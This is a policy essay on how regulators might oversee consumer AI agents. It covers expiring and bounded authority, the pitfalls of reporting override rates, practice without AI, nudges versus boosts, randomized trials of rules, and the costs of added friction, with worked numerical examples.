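A legal duty of loyalty would stop a company from profiting at a user's expense, but it would not specify whether the company's AI agent should serve the user's immediate wishes or their longer-term aims. An agent that met the duty could still order a takeaway every Friday for someone who regrets it the next day.

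### Instructions with limits and an end date

People could settle some of that themselves if the law gave them a right to see, limit and change an agent's standing instructions. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard describes a review for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) that concluded consumers must be able to give agents "bounded, revocable, verifiable authority". O'Hanlon (2026) reports in *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* that the FCA itself has said agents need clear limits.

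British direct debits offer a partial model for AI agents. Customers authorize a company to take varying amounts from their bank accounts, but the company must normally tell them before changing the amount or date, and they can cancel at any time. An agent could work similarly, with a monthly budget and a warning before it spends more than usual.

A stronger rule would make an agent's authority expire, for example after a year, unless the user renewed it. This would interrupt recurring purchases, as replacing a payment card already does unintentionally. If someone ignored the renewal notice, losing a streaming service for a week would be a minor annoyance, but a lapsed car insurance policy could be ruinous. Expiry therefore suits purchases that people can easily do without, and a reminder is safer for the rest.

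### What an override rate would show

Regulators could require companies to report how often users override their agents. This would cost users no time, but the number is easy to misread. Let e be the share of an agent's proposals that are wrong, d the share of those that users reject, and f the share of good proposals that users reject. The override rate is then:

o = ed + (1 − e)f

Three quite different agents could each report an override rate of 2%.

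| Agent | Wrong proposals (e) | Wrong ones rejected (d) | Good ones rejected (f) | Override rate (o) | Mistakes that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly good, with careful users | 2.5% | 80% | 0% | 2% | 0.5% |
| Poor, with inattentive users | 10% | 20% | 0% | 2% | 8% |
| Very good, with fussy users | 1% | 10% | 1.9% | 2% | 0.9% |

The second agent lets through sixteen times as many mistakes as the first. A company under pressure to look good could also lower its rate by making proposals harder to reject.

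Regulators would need a second figure to tell these agents apart. Independent auditors could check a random sample of proposals to estimate the error rate, e. Another option, which Mitchell and colleagues suggest, is to plant known errors and count how many of them users catch. Either would make the requirement more expensive, so it makes more sense for agents that handle pensions or medical appointments than for those that buy groceries.

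### Practice without AI

Where losing a skill could lead to deaths, regulators could require people to work without AI periodically. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration took a step in this direction by encouraging airlines to have pilots fly manually when conditions allowed. It was concerned that constant use of automation could weaken pilots' ability to recover an aircraft.

Occasional practice may not be enough, since the Polish colonoscopy doctors found fewer growths even though they regularly worked without AI. Practice also puts some patients at risk. The inexperienced Norwegian doctors' detection rate was about three percentage points lower after they lost AI, so if they worked without it one day in ten, they would miss polyps in about three more patients per thousand. That risk might be justified if the AI could fail without warning, but the patients examined on those days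 would surely want to know that the AI was off.

Simulators and recorded cases would avoid this risk to patients, if they preserved the skill equally well. There is no good reason to require practice for household shopping.

### Nudges and boosts

Behavioral economists distinguish two ways of helping people decide better without forcing them. A nudge changes how a choice is presented so that people are more likely to choose well, while a boost improves their ability to choose. The psychologist Ralph Hertwig and the philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff developed the idea of boosts.

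With a nudge, every new agent might ask before spending more than $100 unless the user changes the setting. This would protect people who never open the settings page, with almost no effort on their part, but they may learn nothing from it. A company could also use the same method against them by making unlimited spending the default.

A boost might teach people to interpret an agent's warnings. Suppose an agent detects 90% of fraudulent card charges and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. If 10 of 1,000 charges are fraudulent, the agent flags 9 of those and about 50 honest ones, so only 9 of 59 flagged charges, or 15%, are fraud. Many people would assume that a flagged charge is almost certainly fraud, but counting in whole numbers makes the answer easier to see. Someone who learns this method can use it with any agent, or with a medical test.

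A useful boost for people who use agents would teach them that reliability varies between tasks. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on "Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial"* (2026), Shaw says that someone who finds AI reliable for coding may start relying on it for quite different things, such as mental health, without knowing that its accuracy differs there.

Boosts require time and cooperation, so people with little of either may benefit least. Nudges seem better suited to small purchases, which few people would want to be taught about, and boosts to occasional large decisions. The two can also work together. For example, if an agent asks about large purchases by default, people have a chance to use what they have learned.

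### Trials before rules

The mixed results of experiments on friction are a good reason to test a rule before imposing it on everyone. Policies that work well in academic studies often do less in practice. The economists Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos compared trials of nudges and found that those published in academic journals increased the target behavior by an average of 8.7 percentage points. Trials by two large US "nudge units", which work with governments, increased it by an average of 1.4 points. Part of the gap arose because journals tend to publish striking results.

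British regulators have the beginnings of a system for testing AI agents. The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025) reports that in December 2025 NatWest, Lloyds and Starling were working with the FCA to prepare trials of agents with ordinary bank customers. The consumer group Which? supports supervised testing of this kind as long as it is also used to find gaps in regulation. A regulator could also use these product trials to test rules, by randomly giving some customers a pause, a quarterly review or an agent whose authority expires.

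Trials of such rules would need to be large. Suppose 5% of households with an agent make a serious mistake in a year that nobody corrects, and a rule would reduce this to 4%. A trial would need about 6,700 households in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is far more than took part in any of the experiments on checking, but few compared with the number of customers a bank has. The trial should also record how much time the rule takes and who stops using the agent because of it.

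### The case for leaving people alone

If a rule makes users spend 15 seconds confirming each purchase by an AI agent, a user whose agent makes 20 purchases a month spends an hour a year on confirmations. Suppose the user values that hour at $15, and 3% of the agent's 240 yearly purchases are mistakes. If confirming catches a fifth of the mistakes, it prevents about 1.4 a year, so the rule is worthwhile only if those mistakes cost more than about $10 each on average. Most grocery mistakes cost less. A rule covering only the largest purchases could be much more worthwhile.

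The burden would also fall unevenly. The CMA's research paper points out that comparing tariffs, switching providers and resolving complaints are hardest for households with little time or confidence, and that agents could help vulnerable consumers in particular. Someone who reads English with difficulty may get an agent to avoid confusing screens, so a law that adds more of them would take away part of the benefit, while a confident shopper would just click through them.

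UK Finance (2025), which represents British banks, wants regulators to clarify how existing law applies and not to introduce further rules prematurely. Its members have an interest in avoiding new rules, but the CMA also rejects "heavy-handed, sweeping regulation" of AI. Agents are changing quickly enough that a law requiring a particular approval screen could soon be out of date.

Adding friction to delegation can also be paternalistic. Sunstein's objection to making people choose applies to someone who has thought about which decisions matter and delegated the rest to an agent. The objection is weaker when the user can turn the friction off, or when their mistake would harm somebody else.

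These objections apply mainly to rules that slow people down. A ban on hidden commissions takes none of a shopper's time, and a rule requiring easy cancellation saves time. Such rules have drawbacks, since companies may raise prices to cover refunds or make their agents more cautious. But these rules don't depend on a tired person noticing something at the right moment, and people who are happy with their agents can ignore the rules.
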